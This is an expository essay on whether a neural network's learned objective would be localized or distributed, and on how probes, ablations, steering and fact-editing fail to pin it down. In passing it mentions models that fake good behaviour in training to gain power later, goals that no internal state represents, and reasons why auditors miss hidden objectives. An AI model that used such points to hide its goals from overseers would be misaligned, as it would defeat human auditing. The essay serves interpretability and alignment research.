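# Whether a learned objective would be localized or distributed across a neural network

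## Learned objectives and how researchers look for them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, often billions of them. Engineers choose a score, such as the points an agent earns in a game or the accuracy of a language model's next-word predictions, and a training algorithm changes the settings little by little to improve the score. For most networks, nobody knows in any detail how the trained network does well.

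The network may itself have become a kind of optimizer, which compares several options and picks the one that rates best by some internal criterion. That criterion might be one compact representation that a researcher could find and read, or it might be spread across so many parts of the network that no single measurement captures it. The difference matters for AI safety because the criterion may not match the score that the engineers chose.

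### Two optimizers and two objectives

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the network. The trained network, or part of it, may also be an optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". A plainer name is inner optimizer. The criterion an inner optimizer searches by is the learned objective, while the reward or loss that the training algorithm optimizes is the training objective.

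Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a small agent inside the network. When they call a network an optimizer, they mean only that it runs a search algorithm. This definition doesn't guarantee that the optimizer has a specific location in the network, although a phrase like "inner optimizer" suggests that it does.

Programmers write down the training objective but not the learned one. Training selects networks by their outputs, so a network can end up with any criterion that yields good outputs on the training data. Natural selection, for example, favoured ancestors who left more copies of their genes, but it produced brains that pursue other things, such as comfort and company. A couple who decide to have no children may be doing well by their own criteria and very badly by evolution's. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, and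 they add a clearer toy example. An agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. Only a maze with blue doors and some other red object would distinguish the two objectives, and there the agent might navigate with full competence to the wrong thing. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, notes that next-word prediction could also produce a network whose objective agrees with the training objective only on the training data.

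Why would training produce an inner optimizer at all, when a bundle of well-tuned reflexes might do? Hubinger and colleagues sketch a model. Suppose the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget $P$ of optimization power, which they measure in bits: one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a network that can apply $x$ bits of search when it runs costs $f(x)$ of that budget. The rest goes into tuning reflexes, and has to stretch over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

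$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and training favours the $x$ that makes this largest. If each further bit of built-in search costs more than the last, the best $x$ lies where $f'(x) = N$. So the more varied the environment, the more search it pays to build in. The model assumes that situations share nothing and that the cost of search does not depend on $N$, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that such assumptions are questionable. They also name a pressure in the other direction. Search takes time to run, so a training process that penalizes slow computation should prefer precomputed rules.

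We can't tell whether a network is an inner optimizer just by watching its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its human designer did any searching. Every system has a behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define as the objective an observer would infer from its actions, even if that is only "act like a bottle cap". They distinguish optimizers by their internal structure, but concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

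A language model's behaviour can be ambiguous evidence of its goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids to a goal square. In one variant, they left a key on the grid but removed the door it opened. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. These moves could reflect a second goal, a habit learned from text in which keys matter, or confusion about the rules. Arghal and colleagues also note that a system may fail because it lacks skill rather than a goal, and that a system with a bad goal may behave well when doing so is useful to it. They conclude that the field has no established method for attributing goals to such systems, and that researchers have to examine their internals.

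### What there is to look at

The adjustable settings are the network's *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change with the input. A learned objective could leave traces in both. In the maze example, the weights would encode a lasting tendency to head for red things, while the activations for one maze would encode that the red thing is in the upper left corner.

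Networks compute in *layers*, each of which works on the results of earlier ones. In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

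where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives, the attention module $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ moves information between positions in the text, and the block $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ transforms the information at each position; $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its part. Because each layer only adds, the stream at any depth is the sum of the encoded input and everything earlier layers wrote. A late layer can therefore use something that an early layer wrote, with many unrelated steps in between.

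The single coordinates of a layer's activations, its *neurons*, look like the natural things to read. They often turn out to be poor units. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds both to cats and to cars. Researchers therefore look for *features*: properties that the network encodes, which they usually model as directions in the space of activations. On this picture an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum,

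$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with one direction $\phi_i$ per feature and a number $\alpha_i$ for how strongly it is present. The directions may outnumber the dimensions if they overlap slightly, an arrangement that goes by the name of superposition. Barez and colleagues treat the linear picture as a useful approximation, since some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces instead.

Features are what a network encodes. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. In the text "A B C A B", one attention head copies each item's identity to the position after it. A head in a later layer uses those copies to find what followed the earlier B, and the network predicts C. Neither head could do this alone, so a researcher who studied only one would miss the computation.

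### Probes, ablations and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labeled inputs to predict a property of each input from a network's activations alone. Colognese and Jose (2023), in *High level interpretability*, used probes to look for objectives in networks that steer a mouse through a maze. They defined an objective as any criterion by which a system selects actions, which is broad enough to include a thermostat's set temperature. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese better in a network that had learned to seek it than in one that had learned to head for the top-right corner. In the same layers of the cheese-seeking network, probes located a red gem, which was irrelevant to finding the cheese, about as well as they did in a network with random weights.

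A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Nor does a failed probe show that the information is missing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports examples of both problems in an image-processing network that counts objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations between images flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. Probes can also put weight on parts of a network that merely correlate with the property being studied, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found for earlier probes of the plan in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. A flexible enough probe may even compute the property itself. One check, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and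 Liang, is to fit the same probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels.

Probing for objectives has a further problem. In the mazes with red doors, "where the door is" and "where the red thing is" are the same label on every training example, so researchers cannot tell which of the two a probe trained on those mazes has found, however accurate it is.

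To test for use, researchers intervene. *Ablation* removes or resets something inside the network and measures what the behaviour loses. If a probe has found a direction $w$, the simplest version deletes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Elazar and colleagues applied repeated deletions of this kind to language models and called the method "amnesic probing". *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts their finding that how well a probe reads a property does not always match how much the property matters to the task. Belinkov draws the same conclusion from this line of research in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). If behaviour gets worse after a deletion, that is evidence that the network used the deleted information, provided the deletion removed nothing else. Unchanged behaviour is very weak evidence that the network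 did not use it, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route.

*Steering* adds a direction instead of removing one. A common method averages the activations over prompts that a model refuses, subtracts the average over prompts it answers, and adds a multiple of the difference $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model runs, so that $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$. Arditi and colleagues used this method to push models towards or away from refusing, which shows that the direction causally affects refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

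A bigger effect is also not always better evidence. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined methods that learn which part of a network's state to copy from one input into another. Copying the chosen part often changed the output more than copying the entire state, even though the entire state includes that part. Most of this excess disappeared when they changed only the criterion for choosing the part, which showed that it came from searching for a large effect and was little evidence about the network.

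Even a clean intervention does not by itself identify an objective. Changing a maze-solver's internal record of where a wall is will change its route, and so will changing its record of where the cheese is. Both records affect the choice of action, but only the record of the cheese concerns what the agent is after. Colognese and Jose acknowledge that their theory cannot yet separate the objective from the other information that action selection uses, and that they have no method for finding where in a network action selection happens.

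### Why location matters

If a learned objective were in one place, an auditor could read it there, compare it with the intended one, and check it again after further training. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes overwriting it. Researchers would find the network's internal concept for the target they want, find its search process, and make that concept the goal of the search. Wentworth states that the plan assumes a search process whose target can be changed without altering the rest of the process.

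Commenters under his post doubted that assumption. One pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which combines a general search with many components specialized for winning. If its goal were changed to maximizing its number of pawns, the search would still run, but the stored endgame results and the judgments about which moves are promising would become useless. A respondent largely accepted that specialized shortcuts beat fully general methods on most tasks, but argued that systems built on them would not be the general ones that carry most of the risk. Separately, another commenter objected that retargeting a search means changing its shortcuts as well as its goal, because the shortcuts are so specific to both the setting and the goal. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal, such as straight-line distance, which helps in a maze wherever the exit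 is. Neither example shows how closely a trained network's shortcuts are tied to its goal.

A distributed objective would be difficult to identify as well as to edit. A tool might miss it, or recover only a part that an auditor then takes for the whole. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance, and note that components outside the circuit may handle edge cases. That coverage would be enough for many purposes, but it is a problem for studying a learned objective, because the learned and training objectives agree on ordinary inputs and a difference would show on unusual ones.

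Some researchers think the search is misconceived. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether another classifier could identify a network's task from its raw weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, since many different settings can realize the same goal. The experiment gives only limited support for this conclusion. The networks sorted points into two classes and had no options to search among, so they had no learned objective by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Reading weights across a thousand separate networks also differs from reading activations in one. The concern is still valid, because a general-purpose detector would have little to look for if an objective took a different form in every network.

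If a network had a learned objective, what form would it take? Would probes, interventions and the newer tools built on them find it in that form? If they found nothing, would researchers be justified in concluding that the network had no learned objective?

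## What "localized" and "distributed" can mean

A researcher who calls an objective "distributed" might mean that it involves many neurons, that it takes a different form in different situations, or that no state of the network represents it at all. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others. The words "localized" and "distributed" run together at least five questions:

1. Does the objective involve a few neurons or many?
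2. Does it lie along a few directions in the space of activations or along many?
3. Does the network compute and use it in one layer or across many layers?
4. Does one mechanism serve every context, or do different contexts have different mechanisms?
5. Is the objective explicit or implicit? The network encodes an explicit objective in some state, and reads that state when it chooses. An implicit objective exists only in how the computation runs.

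An objective can be localized in one sense and distributed in another, even within a single network. For example, a maze agent might learn to walk to red things. It rates each move it considers and encodes the rating along a single direction that involves all 512 neurons of one layer. The agent uses these ratings only when something red is in view. Otherwise it follows the left-hand wall, a habit that led to red things often enough in training. The rating is spread across neurons but confined to one direction in one layer. The objective is also split between two mechanisms, and only the rating represents it explicitly.

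Mechanisms in real networks can also be localized in one sense and distributed in another. The circuit that continues repeated sequences is one mechanism, but it needs attention heads in two layers. Arditi and colleagues changed how often models refuse by manipulating a single direction in the models' activations, although that direction involves many neurons.

### Neurons and directions

Neurons are just the coordinates in which we record a network's activations. A north-easterly wind has a northerly part and an easterly part, but if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same wind lies along one axis. Similarly, a direction in activation space that involves many neurons lies along a single axis if we rotate the coordinates to match it.

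Take a layer of four neurons, and let $s$ be an objective signal: a number that measures how good the option under consideration is. In one network, which we can call the unrotated one, the signal lies along $u = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. In the rotated network it lies along $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. In each network, the next layer recovers the signal by taking a weighted sum of the neurons, with the signal's own direction as the weights:

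$$u \cdot (s\,u) = s, \qquad v \cdot (s\,v) = 4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5\,s = s.$$

Both networks recover the same number, so they make the same choices. If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the unrotated network loses the whole signal, while the rotated one keeps three of its four equal contributions. If the researcher instead deletes everything along the signal's direction, both networks lose the whole signal, since $s\,v - (v \cdot s\,v)\,v = 0$ and the same holds for $u$.

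| Intervention | Signal left in the unrotated network | Signal left in the rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| None | $s$ | $s$ |
| Set the first neuron to zero | $0$ | $0.75\,s$ |
| Delete the signal's direction | $0$ | $0$ |

The gap grows with the size of the layer. If 4,096 neurons share a signal equally, each contributes about 0.02% of it, and a researcher who switched them off one at a time would probably see no effect. But distributing the signal over neurons does not make its direction harder to find. Two inputs that differ only in the strength of the signal produce activations whose difference is $(s_1 - s_2)\,v$, which is parallel to $v$. Such inputs are difficult to construct, but equally difficult for both networks.

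The example generalizes. For any rotation $R$, any activation $h$ and any set of reading weights $w$,

$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h,$$

so we could rotate all of a layer's activations, together with all the weights that read them, without changing any output. This freedom has a limit. Many networks apply a function to each neuron separately, such as one that resets negative values to zero, and rotating the activations before that step generally changes the result. Individual neurons mean more at such a step than they do in the residual stream, which later layers read mostly through weighted sums.

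An objective that combines several quantities can still be represented along a single direction. Suppose a maze agent rates a move as twice its progress towards the door minus its distance from food. The two quantities may have separate directions, but the layer that reads the rating still reads it along one combined direction. If the agent instead uses progress towards the door when the door is open and distance from food when it is closed, no single direction carries the rating in every maze. Deleting the direction for progress towards the door would then ruin the agent's choices in mazes with open doors and leave them unchanged in the rest, so an experimenter who tested only mazes with closed doors would wrongly conclude that the agent never used that direction.

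A single goal doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that one system may contain several algorithms that steer it towards cheese. Separately, the objective may be in one layer or copied across several. If an early layer recognizes red things, a middle layer rates the moves and a late layer picks one, the objective has a definite place in a longer process. Alternatively, several layers might each hold a copy of the rating, so that deleting one copy changes little.

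### Objectives that no state represents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program, at any level, meant even roughly "I should get my queen out early."

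Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked how a system could have such a preference without ever representing it. He first set aside an easy case, in which the goal is explicit but appears only while the program runs. A program might contain a rule to bring out whichever piece currently has the highest rating. Its code would not mention the queen, but early in a game the running program would construct the goal "deploy the queen". A reader of the code could miss this goal but would find it by inspecting the program's memory during play. A neural network could likewise have an explicit goal that is hard to read from its weights but plain in its activations for a particular input.

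In Cummins's more interesting cases, the goal never appears in memory either. The preference may lie in the order of operations. Suppose the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rule favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, the program will reject move after move until it reaches the queen, even though the ordering looks like a way of holding the queen back. Nothing in the program represents early queen moves as desirable, and we could remove the habit by changing the scoring rule, which isn't about queens.

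A search algorithm can favor some solutions without explicitly representing that preference. For example, an algorithm that looks for a way out of a maze might try every route of one step, then every route of two steps, and so on, stopping at the first success. It always finds a shortest route, although it never scores routes by length. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective. The algorithm's explicit test for whether a route reaches the exit would qualify, but its preference for short routes would not, even though that preference affects which route it chooses. An auditor who found the exit test and interpreted it correctly would therefore know only part of what the algorithm selects for.

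The preference may also depend on the opponents. Cummins imagines a program with poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit this, and the program can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. He compares the program to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". These lead to his house, but nobody could work out where it is without following them on the ground or on a map. Similarly, even a complete record of the program's internal states would contain no goal about the queen, and the pattern might disappear against other opponents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a similar point about a mouse that reliably finds cheese while searching only for something yellow. The goal an observer would ascribe to the mouse depends partly on the maze.

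In Cummins's remaining case, the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and carries it out. It represents the board position but not the instruction, so it cannot use the instruction as a premise or check it against evidence. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. The preference is implicit but sits in a single line that a programmer could delete, so a preference can be implicit without being spread out. The rotated network is the reverse case, because its signal is explicit but involves every neuron in the layer.

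An objective can also be explicitly represented in an unexpected form. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites work by El-Gaby and colleagues that found brain cells in mice that track the animal's progress through a task. The paper takes this as a sign that animals can reach a goal without representing it, and that attempts to find specific goals inside AI systems may be in vain. That conclusion seems too strong, because the brain does represent progress, and the animal may well use that representation to choose what to do. A better lesson is that a probe for a goal's location, such as where the cheese is, could fail on a system that tracks its progress through the task.

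### An older debate about networks without separate beliefs

Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated a version of this question long before anyone looked for objectives in language models. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart discussed how a network could represent a concept by a pattern across many units. According to Barez and colleagues, Hinton also showed that year that networks can learn such representations, and that their neurons encode interpretable features of the concepts. A representation could therefore be both distributed and interpretable.

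*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) drew a much more radical conclusion from distributed networks. It started from the ordinary assumptions that beliefs and desires have contents, cause behaviour, and are "functionally discrete", so that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A desire can also play no part in an action it could have caused. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. Common sense holds that only the second may have made her go this morning. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity.

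Alice's case applies directly to learned objectives. Suppose an agent walks to a red door, and the question is whether it went for the door or for the colour. If the two criteria are separate states, the question has an answer, and an experimenter could look for it by disabling one of them. Otherwise, it may be impossible to disable one criterion alone, and the question may have no answer.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that some networks have no discrete beliefs, using a small network they called Network A as an example. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to classify 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs", as true or false. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "cats have legs" as true, although that proposition was not in its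 training set. Every answer drew on many of the same weights, and each weight helped to encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped to cause an answer.

They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but no identifiable part of Network B held the extra proposition. They argued that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. They said it was too early to tell whether it does.

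The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. The rotated and unrotated networks also differ in the weights that carry the signal, but they compute the same function and hold the signal in an equally compact form. Widespread differences between weights therefore don't rule out a discrete encoding in some other set of coordinates. Ramsey and colleagues considered a similar objection, that an ordinary computer may scatter a stored sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could erase only that sentence. They conceded that their networks might contain a hidden discrete code and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the critics had to give some reason to expect one. Much of today's interpretability research can be read as an attempt to find such codes.

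Other critics suggested that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and this pattern would be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the pattern lasts only as long as the input does, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials while they think about something else. They granted that the network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but argued that we can't separate it from the network's other dispositions, or say that one of them was active while another was idle. A learned objective raises the same difficulty, since an auditor would most like to isolate the lasting tendency to head for red things, not the record of where the red thing is in one maze.

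Some later replies disputed the argument's account of common sense, not its account of networks. They held that ordinary talk of beliefs assumes nothing about internal architecture, so no discovery about weights could refute it. A physics that never mentions tables does not imply that there are no tables. Others argued that distributed networks could supplement explanations in terms of beliefs, and that the lack of easily identifiable symbols proves little. These replies may justify talking about a network's beliefs, but they are less helpful to an auditor, who needs to know whether a network described as having an objective also has some separable state or mechanism that can be read, tested and changed.

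Ramsey and colleagues do not report trying the test that the example of Henry's nap suggests, which is to remove one proposition from Network A and check whether the network retains the other fifteen. Researchers now do something similar with language models by rewriting single facts.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that to change a fact in a network, one should first find where the network stores it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.

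To locate a fact they used Causal Tracing, a method from earlier work by Meng and colleagues. The model first reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives the correct answer, Seattle, a high probability, $p_{\text{clean}}$. The experimenters then add random noise to the model's encoding of "The Space Needle", and the probability collapses to $p_{\text{noised}}$; in their illustration it falls from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, they run the noised prompt again, but copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run at one position in the text. If the probability recovers to $p_{\text{restored}}$, those activations carry information about the fact. The tracing effect is the share of the loss that the copying repairs:

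$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

Hase and colleagues edited facts with several methods, chiefly ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to a weight matrix in one layer's MLP block. An edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They tried the edit at nine of the model's layers and scored each attempt by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. They also tested rephrased prompts, which a good edit should carry over to, and similar subjects, which it should not affect.

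Edits did not work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects, which suggests that facts are not easiest to change where the model stores them. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that the popular editing methods change, but the edits still worked.

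ROME's high success rate can only partly explain these percentages. Its average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for any measure of location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments the choice of layer explained much less of the variance, 58.5% on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt, a task designed to resemble Causal Tracing and of little practical use.

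Hase and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an explanation based on how transformers build up information layer by layer. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. An edit elsewhere may override what those layers contribute, so an edit can work in a place where the fact was not stored. Tracing had still helped to show that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers matter for recalling facts, especially at the last word of the subject, and they did not conclude that it is useless. Their main experiments covered short English prompts and whole layers, in two models that are small by current standards, so finer methods might find a closer link between where a fact is stored and where an edit works.

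The finding limits what we can infer from a successful edit about Ramsey and colleagues' question. Even when an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts unchanged, the model may not have stored that fact as a discrete item. The edit may have added something new that overrides the old information, which could remain as scattered as before.

Results about how a network stores facts, such as the location of Seattle, don't establish how it would store a criterion for choosing. But the difference between detecting information and changing behaviour is likely to matter for both facts and objectives. Suppose a researcher alters one layer of a maze agent, and it stops heading for red things. The researcher has found a place from which to control the agent, but the original tendency may still be in other layers, and may return in mazes the researcher did not try. Finding a layer where edits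 change the agent's behaviour could be enough to retarget it, but an auditor who wants to know what the agent was originally pursuing has to find the states or computation that guided its choices before the edit.

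## One shared objective or many context-dependent dispositions

An auditor's job is easier if one criterion guides all of a network's choices. She can identify it in familiar situations and use it to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar ones. If the network has a separate disposition for each kind of situation, she has to find every one, and the most dangerous may be active only in situations nobody has tested.

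Researchers disagree about which arrangement training tends to produce. They argue mostly from general considerations, such as which arrangement takes less information to specify and how human minds seem to work.

### The case for a shared objective

One reason to expect a shared objective is that it may take fewer bits to specify than many separate dispositions, which means it has a shorter *description length*. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long, complicated maze. A list of every turn on the way out has a high description length, whereas a general method for solving mazes has a fairly low one. If training favours short descriptions, training on that one maze could produce a network that can solve any maze.

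Some made-up numbers show when sharing pays off. Suppose a network faces $K$ kinds of situation, or contexts. If it has a separate criterion for each, and each takes 100 bits, the total is $100K$. A single objective that covers every context takes 500 bits. The network then also needs 2,000 bits of machinery to work out which actions the objective favours, and a 10-bit pointer per context to indicate how the objective applies there. The shared design is cheaper when

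$$500 + 2{,}000 + 10K < 100K,$$

which holds from $K = 28$, where it costs 2,780 bits against 2,800. With 1,000 contexts it costs 12,500 bits against 100,000.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Shared objective is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| None | $K = 28$ |
| The network already has the machinery for another purpose | $K = 6$ |
| The separate criteria overlap, so each costs only 20 bits | $K = 251$ |
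| Each pointer costs 100 bits | Never |

A language model might well have machinery for planning already. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people often plan, so a network that learns to predict them may have to model planning, and could use the same machinery for its own choices. But if contexts have little in common, the pointers have to contain most of the information, and a shared objective saves nothing.

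The calculation matters only if training favours short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost all training methods to do so to some degree, partly because programmers penalize complexity and partly because networks tend to fit simple patterns. For example, Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add pairs it had not seen, which it couldn't have done with a separate rule for each pair. One rule covers all of addition, but it is much less clear that one objective covers everything training rewards.

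A design can also be short but hard for training to reach. Training improves a network in small steps. In the example, a separate criterion starts to help as soon as its 100 bits are in place, while the shared design needs 2,500 bits before it handles any context. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem for search algorithms in general, since much of the algorithm may have to be present before performance improves. They also doubt that deep learning compresses as strongly as evolution did, because evolution selects genes, which specify a brain only indirectly, while a training algorithm sets every weight directly.

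In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth argues that capable networks will probably contain a search process that can solve many different problems. A route-finding algorithm is a simple example, because it accepts any start and any destination. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route to Sacramento by running the same procedure with a different destination. Training on varied tasks should favour such a process because it is useful for so many of them. Such a search needs a target, which some state of the network has to supply.

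That state need not be a lasting objective. While the algorithm works on the first leg of the journey, its target is Sacramento, and an auditor who read the target then would learn nothing about Seattle. Different contexts could also supply unrelated targets to the same search. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (Hobbhahn and Peigné, 2023) expected roughly this, with many separate values using the same problem-solving circuits. If the machinery takes 2,000 bits and each of $K$ contexts has its own 20-bit target, the total is $2{,}000 + 20K$ bits, which is less than either of the other designs from $K = 26$ to $K = 49$. The argument from search is therefore better evidence for shared machinery than for a shared objective.

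The strongest support for a shared objective would come from behaviour in new situations. Training can adjust a network's rules only after they have failed, but search can find a good action the first time a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly without search, while the best chess and Go programs of 2019 combined learned judgments with hand-coded search. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, observes that people can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first attempt. An AI that matches them across many tasks presumably needs a similar ability.

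Suppose a maze agent has one rule for doors, another for walls and a third for keys. Each may work well, but nothing makes them serve the same goal in a maze that combines them in a new way. If an agent steadily pursued one goal across many such mazes, separate rules would explain its behaviour poorly. Whether networks do this is an empirical question. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' grids picked up a useless key, which is at least a reason for doubt. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would make a network's behaviour coherent, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

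### Limited time to compute

Even if a shared objective is simple to specify, a network may have too few layers to use it. A transformer produces each word, or piece of a word, in a single *forward pass* through a fixed stack of layers. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take. Hobbhahn and Peigné argue that a network that used its $n$ layers for $n$ steps of search would probably perform worse than one that used shortcuts.

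Repeating a step also takes extra bits in a transformer, because each layer has its own weights. Search applies the same step many times, so training has to build that step separately in every layer that runs it. In the example above, suppose one step takes 2,000 bits and the network needs ten. The machinery then takes 20,000 bits, and a shared objective needs fewer bits than context-dependent dispositions only from $K = 228$. A *recurrent* network avoids this duplication because it runs the same weights many times.

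Training could instead store conclusions in the weights. If the red thing in a set of mazes is usually on the left, the network can learn to turn left without working out each time why that is a good idea. Hobbhahn and Peigné compare this to a chess grandmaster who has one second per move. She has no time to optimize by searching through variations, so she relies on judgments shaped by the optimization she did earlier, over years of slower calculation.

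Stored judgments can be very good. Hobbhahn and Peigné cite the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, which they place above the best human players. The network might also simulate some moves internally, so they don't conclude that it uses only stored judgments.

Stored conclusions are a problem for an auditor because the objective behind them may never appear in the network's activations. For example, the network can turn left without computing anything about red things. Some stored conclusions will also stop serving the objective when the mazes change, so the network may behave as if it had several objectives even though all its conclusions came from one.

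The limit on steps applies to a single forward pass. A language model that reasons in writing can take many more steps because it reads its own words, and Hobbhahn and Peigné accept that this could support fairly complicated reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that being able to save intermediate results would make inner optimizers more likely. Such a model could work out the consequences of one objective over several pages, although each forward pass might still rely on stored habits.

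### A stack of heuristics

Hobbhahn and Peigné expect researchers to find that transformers optimize through a "complicated stack of heuristics", with elements borrowed from several search methods and different shortcuts in different contexts, rather than through an optimizer module that can be separated from the rest of the network. They think current models already optimize in a messy and limited way and will get better at it gradually, so there will be no clear warning sign when optimization begins.

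They predict from this view that a network that learns to solve small optimization problems will not rediscover the textbook method. Their example is the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The textbook method breaks this into smaller problems of the same kind, but they expect a network to use heuristics that only partly resemble that method. They predict the same for networks that solve mazes or play chess. They also expect a general-purpose language model to play chess without using an internal optimizer, and to use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm can play both.

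Later evidence goes against the broadest version of the first prediction. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found that a Sokoban-playing network builds its plans by repeating the same small step. But that network is recurrent, and Hobbhahn and Peigné had said that more recurrence would force them to rethink all their arguments. The result also doesn't show what a transformer does with a knapsack problem, or whether a language model uses the same circuits for chess and Go.

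The prediction about chess and Go is also hard to test fairly. A model has to recognize different pieces and apply different rules in the two games, so some of its circuits will differ in any case. The relevant circuits are those that compare possible moves. Hobbhahn and Peigné suggest running a model in closely matched settings and looking for where its circuits diverge. Even then, a researcher might not recognize an unfamiliar kind of search. *Searching for Search*, an earlier post that Hobbhahn and Peigné build on, warns that possible search algorithms vary much more widely than the usual examples suggest.

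Hobbhahn and Peigné suggest that experiments on small networks may teach us little about large ones. They compare the attempt to studying how babies plan hand movements to understand how adults would plan to take over the world. The commenter who expected many values to share problem-solving circuits agreed that findings might not transfer directly, but thought researchers who understand neither kind of network should still start with the simpler kind.

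### Are goals more than patterns of behaviour?

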